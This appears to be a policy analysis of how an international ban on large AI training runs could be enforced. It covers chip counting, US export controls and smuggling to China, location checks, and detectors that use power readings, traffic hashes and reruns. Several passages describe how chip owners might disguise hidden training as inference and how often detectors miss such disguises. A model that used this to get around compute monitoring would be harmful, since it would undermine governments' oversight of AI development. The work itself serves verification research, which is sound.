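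Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have dealt with production sites in many countries, but chips are easier than a chemical plant to move before inspectors arrive. The count of 97 production sites also includes only those that members declared. After Syria joined in 2013, inspectors spent years questioning gaps in its declaration.

The IAEA is the best precedent for continuous counting. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Chips would be easier to count in one respect, because they come in whole units with serial numbers, whereas some nuclear material is liquid or powder that can't be measured exactly. But unplugged chips would be harder to detect, because they don't give off radiation as nuclear material does. A data centre with 100,000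 chips in eight-chip servers has 12,500 servers, so sealing every server in two such data centres would take 25,000 seals, more than the IAEA has in use worldwide. Inspectors would have to seal racks or whole rooms instead.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the nuclear material that Iraq had declared, but those inspections missed its secret weapons programme. This is the agency's most relevant failure for counting chips, because inspectors can count carefully at declared sites and still learn little about undeclared ones.

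Governments have sometimes written rules to fit what they can detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. The equivalent for AI would be to set the training ceiling no lower than governments can enforce, which could mean 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. MIRI has instead put safety ahead of ease of enforcement.

### A trial count

Governments could find out how good a search is before they depend on it. One approach needs no hidden chips. Two teams search the same region separately, one using sales records and the other using power data and interviews, and then compare their lists. Suppose that the first finds 800 clusters, the second finds 500, and 400 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's clusters, so it has probably found about half of all clusters. That gives an estimate of the total:

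**800 × 500 ÷ 400 = 1,000 clusters**

Together the teams found 900, and the overlap between their finds implies that about 100 escaped both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The method works only if the two searches are independent. An owner who is trying to hide will avoid leaving both kinds of evidence, so the estimate will be too low.

To test whether searchers can find deliberately hidden chips, a team would have to hide some. It would set up clusters of 16, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents in ordinary-looking buildings with false paperwork, and the searchers would have a fixed time to find them. If they found all 30 hidden clusters of 100 chips, that would be fairly strong evidence that they miss fewer than one in ten, because searchers who missed one in ten would find all 30 only about 4 per cent of the time. Showing with similar confidence that they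 miss fewer than one in a hundred would take about 300 clusters.

Even then, the trial would test only whether private violators can be found with the local government's help. To test whether states can catch each other, the United States and China would each have to hide some chips at home, leave a sealed list of the locations with a third party, and let the other side search for them. Both would hesitate, since a successful search would reveal how their intelligence services work. The disclosures and joint tests in MIRI's staged plan would not show whether one side could find chips the other had hidden.

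The standard a search must meet would depend on the ban. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, searchers would have to find nearly every cluster of 10,000 chips within a few months, and there is a good chance that they could. For MIRI's ceiling, they would have to find nearly every cluster of 100 chips in the same time, while a government tried to hide them.

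## Whether states outside a ban can be kept from getting chips

The largest attempt at chip denial so far is the United States' effort, since October 2022, to keep the best AI chips out of China. Its export controls are meant to preserve an American lead, not to enforce a training ban, and American companies have trained ever larger models while the controls were in force. The record is good evidence of how well a government can withhold chips from a state that wants them, but it provides little evidence about whether withholding them would stop dangerous training.

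Preserving a lead over China and enforcing a ban also require different limits on chips. The United States keeps a large lead if China has a tenth of its computing power. A ban has to keep an outside state below a fixed number of chips, however many the United States owns. That number is about 10,800 H100s if the ban is to prevent nine-month training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or 108 if the limit is 10^24.

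### Four years of changing rules

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first rule, which required exporters to get a licence to send China the most powerful AI chips or the tools for making them. The rule defined those chips partly by the speed of their links to other chips, so Nvidia designed versions with slower links, such as the H800, and sold them to Chinese customers legally. BIS's second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped link speed from the definition, so it covered the H800 too. From November 2023 exporters also needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

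In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a much broader control, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for trusted buyers, and exporters had until 15 May to comply, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2025). Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime (*BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*). The rule was the closest any government has come to the worldwide permission system that a training ban would need.

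The withdrawal left exporters unsure which rules still applied. A year later they were asking whether they still needed licences to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had to confirm in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that they did.

By then the government had also loosened its main rule. Until January 2026, officials refused by default to license exports of high-performance AI chips to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the change to case-by-case decisions with strict conditions, which made exports of Nvidia's H200, the successor to the H100, possible. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), capped exports of a chip to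 China at half the volume sold to American customers. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences.

In under two years, the United States went from planning a worldwide licensing system for chips to allowing sales to China of chips it had previously blocked. A training ban might have to last for decades, and chip denial would have to continue through many such policy changes.

### Renting chips across a border

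The early controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting the chips they could not buy. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that supplying computing power over a network was not an export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of this gap with an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS filed the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026 and brought it into force three days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the site will give a Chinese company access to "a significant volume of computing power". The same applies to companies from Macau and from the other countries under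 an American arms embargo, such as Iran and North Korea.

The rule restricting AI chip sales applies based on where the customer has its headquarters. It covers data centres "wherever located", so it includes a site in Norway that rents enough chips to a Beijing company. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) described the restrictions more narrowly, as covering data centres in embargoed countries.

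Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. In H100s, the threshold comes to:

**12,000,000 ÷ (990 × 16) ≈ 760 chips**

At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s can perform about 7 × 10^24 operations in nine months. A limit of 760 H100s per customer, set to protect an American lead, would therefore work fairly well for a ban on training above 10^25 FLOP. It would be much too loose for MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which a customer just below the limit could reach in 39 days.

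The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses products or videos for users. That exemption would be a problem in a training ban, because an operator could use the same chips to train a language model instead.

A data centre that already serves Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". The penalty applies to the operator's future orders because BIS cannot switch off chips already in Malaysia. This is a strong threat to a cloud company that wants next year's chips, but a much weaker one to a government that already has enough chips for its planned training run.

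The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. The rule makes it harder for designers in restricted countries to have their chips made at foreign factories. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the American export system.

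*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. This leaves a large gap in compute denial, but the gap matters less for a training ban because American inspectors could enter those buildings.

Suppliers reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean press report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and banks put related loans on hold. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This is the best evidence in the record that denial can work fast,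 because a few companies sell nearly all the servers and a region's supply stops when they stop selling to it.

### How many chips reached China anyway

Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At Epoch AI's figure of nearly 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or more if many of the chips are newer models that do more work per watt. Chinese companies held roughly a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, so smuggling may have doubled their supply.

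The estimate rests largely on private data that outsiders cannot check. It begins from a mismatch in the supply chain: SemiAnalysis has for years counted more chips leaving the factories than it can find in data centres outside China. Public trade statistics offer a partial check, and the reasoning goes in three steps:

1. China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it shipped them, so the gap consists of servers that travelled through other countries.
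2. Many of those servers could be ordinary machines that anyone may sell to China, because the customs category covers both kinds.
3. The average price distinguishes them. Servers from Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines.

Using this method, SemiAnalysis finds at least $11 billion of trade in 2026. That would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight. Those chips could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under two weeks, even if each were only as fast as an H100.

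The price step is the weakest, because an average price does not show how many AI servers it includes or whether some had licences. But the figure also excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it may miss the largest flow of diverted chips, which SemiAnalysis believes passes through the United States. Juniewicz's earlier estimate of $3 billion covered only the Malaysian route in 2024–25. The two figures differ in period and coverage, so they do not give a reliable rate of growth, but both represent far more than the few thousand chips that could be diverted without defeating a ban.

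Few people now dispute that smuggling happens. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people are smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China.

Prosecutors have caught a small part of the trade. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced one of the largest cases, in which a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. That is about 1.5 per cent of the $11 billion trade that SemiAnalysis found for 2026 alone.

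### The Megaspeed inquiry

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, shows how slowly an investigation can move. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 on suspicion that it was passing restricted Nvidia chips to buyers in China. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list the next month, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive.

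The government took another 17 months to restrict the company. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six other firms in Southeast Asia to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything under American export control, and officials will deny applications by default.

Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the government cited a "significant risk" of chip diversion in the listing but did not say that any had occurred. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Liang (2026) reports in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* that inquiries in both countries continue.

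Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, which would buy 400,000 H100s at $30,000 each. Nobody has shown publicly how many of the chips from these deals went to China, if any.

Politics may have caused part of the delay. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, cites reports that Commerce paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The blacklisting then reportedly stalled for months despite pressure from the Treasury Secretary. If the reports are right, the investigators could have acted sooner, but their own government held them back.

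At least 23 months passed between the start of the inquiry and the blacklisting. A delay that long is a serious concern for a training ban, because a state with 10,000 smuggled H100s could complete two training runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time.

Megaspeed also operated across several countries, so American officials depended on other governments. According to Tan's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026), Malaysia began preparing an advisory to its data centre operators after the listing. The economies of Malaysia and its neighbours have a lot to lose from strict enforcement. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of capacity in Southeast Asia's data centre boom at between 32 and 63 per cent. A range that wide suggests nobody has a good record of who the customers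 are.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let a government notice a diverted chip much sooner. The usual design relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. The server measures how long the answer took. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip in southern Malaysia that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds can be no farther away than this:

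**200 km per millisecond × 2 milliseconds ÷ 2 = 200 km**

Dividing by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a signal from Singapore. An owner can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip seem farther away.

The method is cheap because it needs no satellite receiver or inspector. It depends on the key staying inside the chip, since anyone who extracted the key could use it to respond from another machine. A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot respond. Officials would have to treat a missing response as a reason to visit, and there would be many false alarms from chips that had broken or were waiting in a warehouse.

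If location checks had covered Megaspeed's purchases, investigators could have had a list within days of chips that did not respond or were far from where they were supposed to be. But the checks do not show who is using a chip over the internet, and nobody can collect a chip from a state outside the ban. They are most useful for stopping the next shipment to the same buyer.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would, on its own initiative, require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits. Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would have to make either location checks or stock monitoring compulsory for exports of advanced AI chips.

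That bill is close to passing but is not yet law. Faisal reports that congressional leaders agreed to attach it and two others to the annual defence bill, and that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December. One of the others, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, and would also restrict remote access. The Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill that the House passed in January 2026, would give the Commerce Department explicit power over such access. BIS already claims that power in its November rule, but a statute would be harder for a later administration to drop than a regulation.

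### What China can make for itself

Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each can do about four-fifths as much computation as an H100, so that output would equal about 480,000 H100s, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about six days.

Shortages of advanced lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory limit Chinese chip production. The Dutch government does not let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so Chinese factories print their finest circuits with older machines in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips. High-bandwidth memory is scarce because the United States restricts its export to China.

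The MATCH Act, the third bill attached to the defence package, is meant to maintain those shortages. It would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. Negotiators softened one provision to let companies service restricted machines in China with American permission. These machines need regular maintenance, so a complete ban on servicing would wear down the factories China already has. ASML expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China, so allies would bear much of the policy's cost.

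Rhodium Group estimates how much difference enforcement could make, comparing the computing power installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese companies, including what they rent:

| Scenario | American lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| China may rent American chips through big US cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
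| Strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access, and no H200 licences | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement of chip export controls greatly strengthens the American lead through 2027, but by 2030 China's own chip production matters more than any US action against smuggling.

None of these outcomes would enforce a training ban. The United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if it added no more, a seventeenfold lead would leave China with about 850,000. That is enough to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in three and a half days and one of 10^27 in about five weeks. The American stock is growing fast, so a seventeenth of it in 2030 would be far more.

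Chinese laboratories have also needed fewer chips than many people expected. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. The run took around 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which was small by American standards but three times MIRI's ceiling. MIRI estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, which implies that the United States led by only about half a year after three years of controls. The lead might have been smaller without the controls, but it isn't known by how much.

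### Whether a coalition could contain the rest

MIRI argues that a coalition could contain states that refuse to join, because it would hold most of the chips, chip factories and cloud services that rent out chips. The record of American chip controls supports part of this argument. When suppliers stopped shipping to Southeast Asia, no rival seller could replace them. American law also covers foreign-made chips if their makers used American technology. A coalition that included Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have even more control over supply.

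If China stays outside the ban, denying it chips would not stop it from training frontier-scale models. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 15 days. Export controls cannot take those chips away, and China's factories can replace at least some of them as they wear out. Denial might still keep China from runs ten or a hundred times larger, which would be useful if only runs that large were dangerous.

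The coalition would be in a much better position if China joined the ban. China is the largest buyer of smuggled chips, and it would have promised to stop buying them. Its police could also go after dealers whom American investigators cannot reach. Inspectors would watch its chip factories, so those would no longer be a rival source of supply. No other country outside the American alliance network is close to making advanced AI chips at scale.

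States that stayed outside the ban would still have the chips they already owned. Roughly 18 per cent of the world's AI chip capacity, about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, was outside the United States and China at the end of 2025. Much of it is in countries that would probably join, but a single state that kept 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. The ban would therefore be hardest to enforce in its early years, because denial would cut off new chips immediately but existing stocks would shrink only as chips failed.

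Smuggling would also have to fall a great deal. If 220,000 chips reached China in 2026, an outsider would need only a twentieth of that number to do a nine-month training run of 10^26 FLOP, and one in 2,000 to do a run of 10^24. China has more money and more buyers than any likely outsider, so its imports are a poor guide to what North Korea, for example, could get. Tighter rules and a chip registry would also help. A coalition that included China would have a fair chance of keeping most outsiders below 10^26 FLOP. It could not rely on denial to keep them below 10^24, because the 108 chips needed would fit in fourteen servers, and no border control has ever been good enough to reliably stop so small a quantity.

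If China joined the ban, it and the United States would also each have to refuse chips to their partners outside the ban. The United States would need to believe that China was not supplying Russia, and China would want the same assurance about American partners in the Gulf. A member that secretly supplied chips to an outsider could benefit from a forbidden model without training it on its own territory.

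People disagree over whether export controls make China more likely to join a ban, and Rhodium Group describes two camps. Anthropic and many advocates of tight controls believe the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if China slows too, which makes strict denial a condition of any pause. Jensen Huang and others reply that tighter controls speed up China's push for self-sufficiency. Both effects may be real. Denial widens the gap between the two countries for a few years and lets Washington offer to lift restrictions in return for China's signature. But it also encourages China to build its own chip factories, which would make China harder for a later coalition to contain, and it may persuade officials in Beijing that a training ban is just a continuation of the export controls.

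Poorer states would have reason to stay out of a ban that denied them chips, because it would leave them dependent on the countries that have chips. A coalition could instead offer these states access to existing models, run in data centres that its members own and operate. The November rule already allows something similar, since chips sent to Malaysia or Brazil need no new licence if an American-headquartered company buys them and the required reports go to Washington. The offer would give governments that mainly want AI for their hospitals and businesses less reason to smuggle chips, but it would not satisfy a government that wants a model no foreign power can switch off.

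## Whether permitted chips can be kept from forbidden training

A ban that lets people keep using existing models leaves most AI chips running, and a change of software is enough to switch those chips to training a new model, without new hardware. Governments therefore have to control what permitted chips do as well as who holds them.

How closely inspectors have to watch depends on the training limit. Suppose the owner of a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s secretly diverts 1 per cent of its computing. Those 1,000 chips would take eight years to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP, so inspectors enforcing that limit could tolerate an error of this size. The same chips would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

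According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors at a known data centre must confirm that the declared work ran, that it complied with the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. The last is usually the hardest to confirm, because an owner can produce records of the work that ran but has no record to show that nothing else did.

### Shavit's scheme and what followed

The idea of proving which training runs took place goes back to Shavit's 2023 design, in which inspectors would compare snapshots of the chips' memory with the owner's transcripts of training runs. The inspectors and the owner would together repeat parts of a run to check that the training described in its transcript would have produced the snapshot.

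A snapshot without a matching transcript points to an undeclared run. Inspectors can treat anything the owner cannot explain as suspect, so they don't have to recognise forbidden training by its appearance.

Shavit presented the design as a list of problems to solve, the hardest of which was making chips whose logs a government's hackers could not falsify. Developers have since released a limited version of signed certificates that record how a chip produced a model. But most of the 2026 experiments tested checks that work from outside the chip and that inspectors could add to hardware already in use. The table summarises the main methods.

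| Method | What it checks | What it needs | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether anyone moves, rewires or tampers with equipment | Access to the site | Available |
| Power readings | Whether electricity use fits the permitted work | Meters outside the owner's control | Tested on single chips and in simulations |
| Traffic records | What data enters and leaves | Devices on every outside link | Designed but not built |
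| Reruns | Whether declared work gives the declared results | Full records and trusted computers | Tested for inference |
| Slow links | Whether chips can train together | Restricted cabling | Uses existing equipment |
| On-chip licences | Whether a chip has permission to run | New security features | At the research stage |
| Powering down | Whether chips are off | Inspectors and seals | Available |

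### Inspectors and cameras

Resident inspectors could start work soonest. Data centres already have security cameras, and inspectors could add tamper-evident ones, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites. Host-country staff would accompany the inspectors, as they have in arms-control inspections for decades.

People and cameras can confirm that nobody has moved a server or added a cable. They cannot show what a chip is computing, because a rack looks the same whether it is training a model or serving customers. Their main use is to protect other instruments, such as power meters, which the owner could otherwise remove unnoticed.

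### Reading the power supply

Training and inference produce different patterns in a chip's electricity use. In each training step, the chip runs the model forwards, works backwards to find how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. During inference, the chip only runs the model forwards.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The parameter update was the clearest sign of training.

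They then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested software on each disguise after training it on the others. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a test for the update to the model's weights raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so even undetected training would give outsiders more time.

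Chips have built-in sensors that could do a similar job without a probe. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used them to classify 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip and were right 98.2 per cent of the time. Accuracy on the most difficult disguised runs was between 43 and 87 per cent. Their method misclassified about 3 per cent of permitted runs as training. At that rate, checking 10,000 honestly used chips once each would produce about 300 false alarms, though inspectors could reduce that number by accepting more missed violations. The sensor readings pass through software that the chips' owner controls, so inspectors could rely on them only if the chips protected the readings from tampering.

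Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that doesn't require inspectors to anticipate each way of disguising training. It learns only what the permitted work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

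At that rate, 100,000 chips would set off more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at the same time. The test also used a tiny model and only three kinds of permitted activity, while a commercial data centre may run hundreds. The monitor depends on an honest recording of the permitted work, and Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and keep testing the monitor with known examples of training.

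A single meter for a whole site would be much easier to install. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and pause about once a second to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, the software detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings taken only twice a second, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

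Only one of eight simulated kinds of disguise hid many runs. In its strongest form, it concealed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but the detection software still caught 87 per cent of the disguised runs within a day. In a small trial, this disguise also increased the compute needed for training by 93 per cent.

Detecting a forbidden run within a day is fast enough if the limit is 10^26 FLOP, which 100,000 H100s need about a month to reach. The same chips would reach MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours, or about 13.5 hours with the extra compute. The software had caught only 75 per cent of the disguised runs after six hours, so some alarms would come after the forbidden run had finished.

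The results need confirming at a real data centre. The simulated training run used 90 per cent of the site's AI power, so the test is weak evidence about smaller runs. Some permitted inference also has a regular rhythm and could cause a false alarm.

### Recording and rerunning the work

A power reading can raise suspicion, but inspectors need records to establish what happened. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes getting them from a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device calculates a short code, called a hash, from all the traffic, and the hash changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they can choose some at random and require the owner to submit the original data to a secure facility, which checks the data against the hashes and reruns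 the work.

Neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. Optical splitters let the owner see everything sent to the inspectors and confirm that they receive only hashes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months from cheap materials. The device would not stop a hidden training run, but it should make the results difficult to send out, since a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The design assumes that guards control what people carry in and out.

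Rounding used to complicate reruns. Chips round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Two runs of the same model may therefore differ slightly, and a dishonest owner could blame any discrepancy on rounding.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of this variation is predictable. Repeated runs matched exactly when they used the same chip type, software, number format, division of work among chips, and number of requests processed together. The owner would have to log only the number of requests for each pass through the model, since the other conditions seldom change. A few routines for compressed models still gave randomly varying results.

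Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the exact arithmetic of four Nvidia chip types on an ordinary processor. Inspectors could use it to check a result without trusting any AI chip. One expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that emulating AI chips would cost around 10,000 times as much as the original computation, so the method would suit only small samples.

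Small samples can be enough. If a fraction *p* of the owner's records is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, their chance of finding at least one false record is:

**1 − (1 − p)^k**

With 3,200 checks, inspectors have a 96 per cent chance of catching an owner who has falsified one record in a thousand. Larger data centres don't need more checks. In a site with 100,000 H100s, one part in a thousand is the work of 100 chips, which would need 292 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. Random reruns could therefore help enforce even MIRI's low ceiling, provided the records cover everything the chips did.

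Power readings help to test that condition. The energy a site uses has three parts:

**Total energy = energy for declared work + energy for hidden work + overhead**

Inspectors can measure a chip's total power draw but not how much each computation contributes, and the energy per operation varies with the number format and operating conditions. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this variation on Nvidia A100s in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* In the worst case, inspectors with only a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because some number formats run faster than others. It fell to 5.9 per cent when inspectors could rerun the declared work under the same conditions and strict rules limited the owner's other choices.

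If that margin held for 100,000 H100s, the hidden capacity could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 200 days and 10^24 in about two days. Combining the two methods works far better than using either alone. With other supporting evidence, the combination might be adequate to enforce the higher limit, but it is far from adequate for the lower one.

### Slowing the links between chips

Inspectors could worry less about detecting training if permitted chips were poorly suited to it. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests connecting these chips with slow cables, because training with 2025 methods moves much more data between chips than inference does.

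A rough calculation shows the difference. Suppose that several groups of chips train a model with 100 billion parameters, and each group sends out a 16-bit change for every parameter after each step. That is 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. At MIRI's limit of 25 gigabits per second, the exchange takes:

**1,600 ÷ 25 = 64 seconds**

A step that might take a second over fast links now takes over a minute. Sending answers to customers is hardly affected, because the same link can carry about 15 million tokens a second even if each token travels in a 200-byte wrapper, as Cankaya and colleagues assume.

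Inspectors can check cables visually, which requires no new chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also describes sealed monitors that owners could add to existing hardware to report how much data passes between chips.

Large models need fast links among the chips that run each copy, so the restriction has to apply between small groups of chips. Each group could still do some training. A server with eight H100s would take about a year to reach 10^23 FLOP, MIRI's limit for post-training, so groups of that size seem tolerable. A rack of 72 newer chips would be a much bigger problem.

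Better training methods could make slow links less of an obstacle. Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that developers will learn to train across distant sites with little loss of efficiency. If that happens, inspectors will have to slow the links further, which may eventually interfere with inference too.

### Licences and off-switches inside the chip

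The controls described so far depend on inspectors staying at the site. A chip that stopped working unless someone renewed its licence would remain under control even if the owner expelled the inspectors, which is why such features attract so much interest.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares three ways to build the necessary meter. The first would spread up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with its own usage allowance that falls as the chip works. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. The second would use a sealed second processor, which Al Ramiah and colleagues also proposed. The third and cheapest would adapt performance counters that the H100 already has. Their makers intended them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against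 a determined opponent.

Like the Compute Pause Button, a meter that only counts operations cannot distinguish inference from training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore suggests making each renewal depend on signed records of what the chip has run. Shavit's logs would then be used for enforcement, since a chip with unexplained work would not be renewed and would soon stop running.

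Such a lock has to withstand a government that owns the chip and can take it apart. Comparable security features have a poor record so far. Intel reported that researchers had found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's in 2024 alone. Manufacturers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after they sell the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A remote off-switch would also give whoever controlled it a means of sabotage, so proposals would require several parties to approve its use.

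Forecasts of how long this will take vary widely. MIRI expected secure monitoring features to take two to five years. Ansari cites a 2024 estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and another four years to deploy them widely. If the companies had started in January 2024, the controls would be widespread between mid-2029 and early 2032. But the earliest development date passed in mid-2025, and in April 2026 Ansari still classed on-chip metering as an idea without a working prototype. Estimates from experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

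A narrower tool is closer to being ready. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that providers could comply within two to three years with a rule requiring them to use secure hardware to prove which model produced an answer. Some cloud companies already sell the underlying technology, but the best-known AI services don't offer such proof to their customers. The proof would confirm the inference that a provider declares, but it wouldn't rule out other work, such as forbidden training.

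Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort. The 2026 experiments made progress towards that, nearly all of it with methods that work outside the chip. A ban that began now would have to rely on inspectors, cables and meters, and on rerunning computations once governments had built the facilities to do so.

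### Switching chips off

MIRI's draft would have owners switch off any chips that inspectors cannot check. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this as a last resort, with inspectors from rival states confirming that the chips have no power. The inspectors would need to check only for missing seals, moved equipment or any sign of power.

Switching chips off is the most certain way to keep them out of forbidden training, and the most expensive, because they stop earning money. At the 2023 rental price of $5 an hour per chip, switching off 100,000 H100s would cost $12 million a day in lost use. Better verification therefore saves money, because any data centre that inspectors learn to check can stay open.

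### When training looks like inference

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. A model produces many answers, software grades them, and the developer updates the model so that good answers become more likely. Producing the answers is inference, and it can account for most of the computing.

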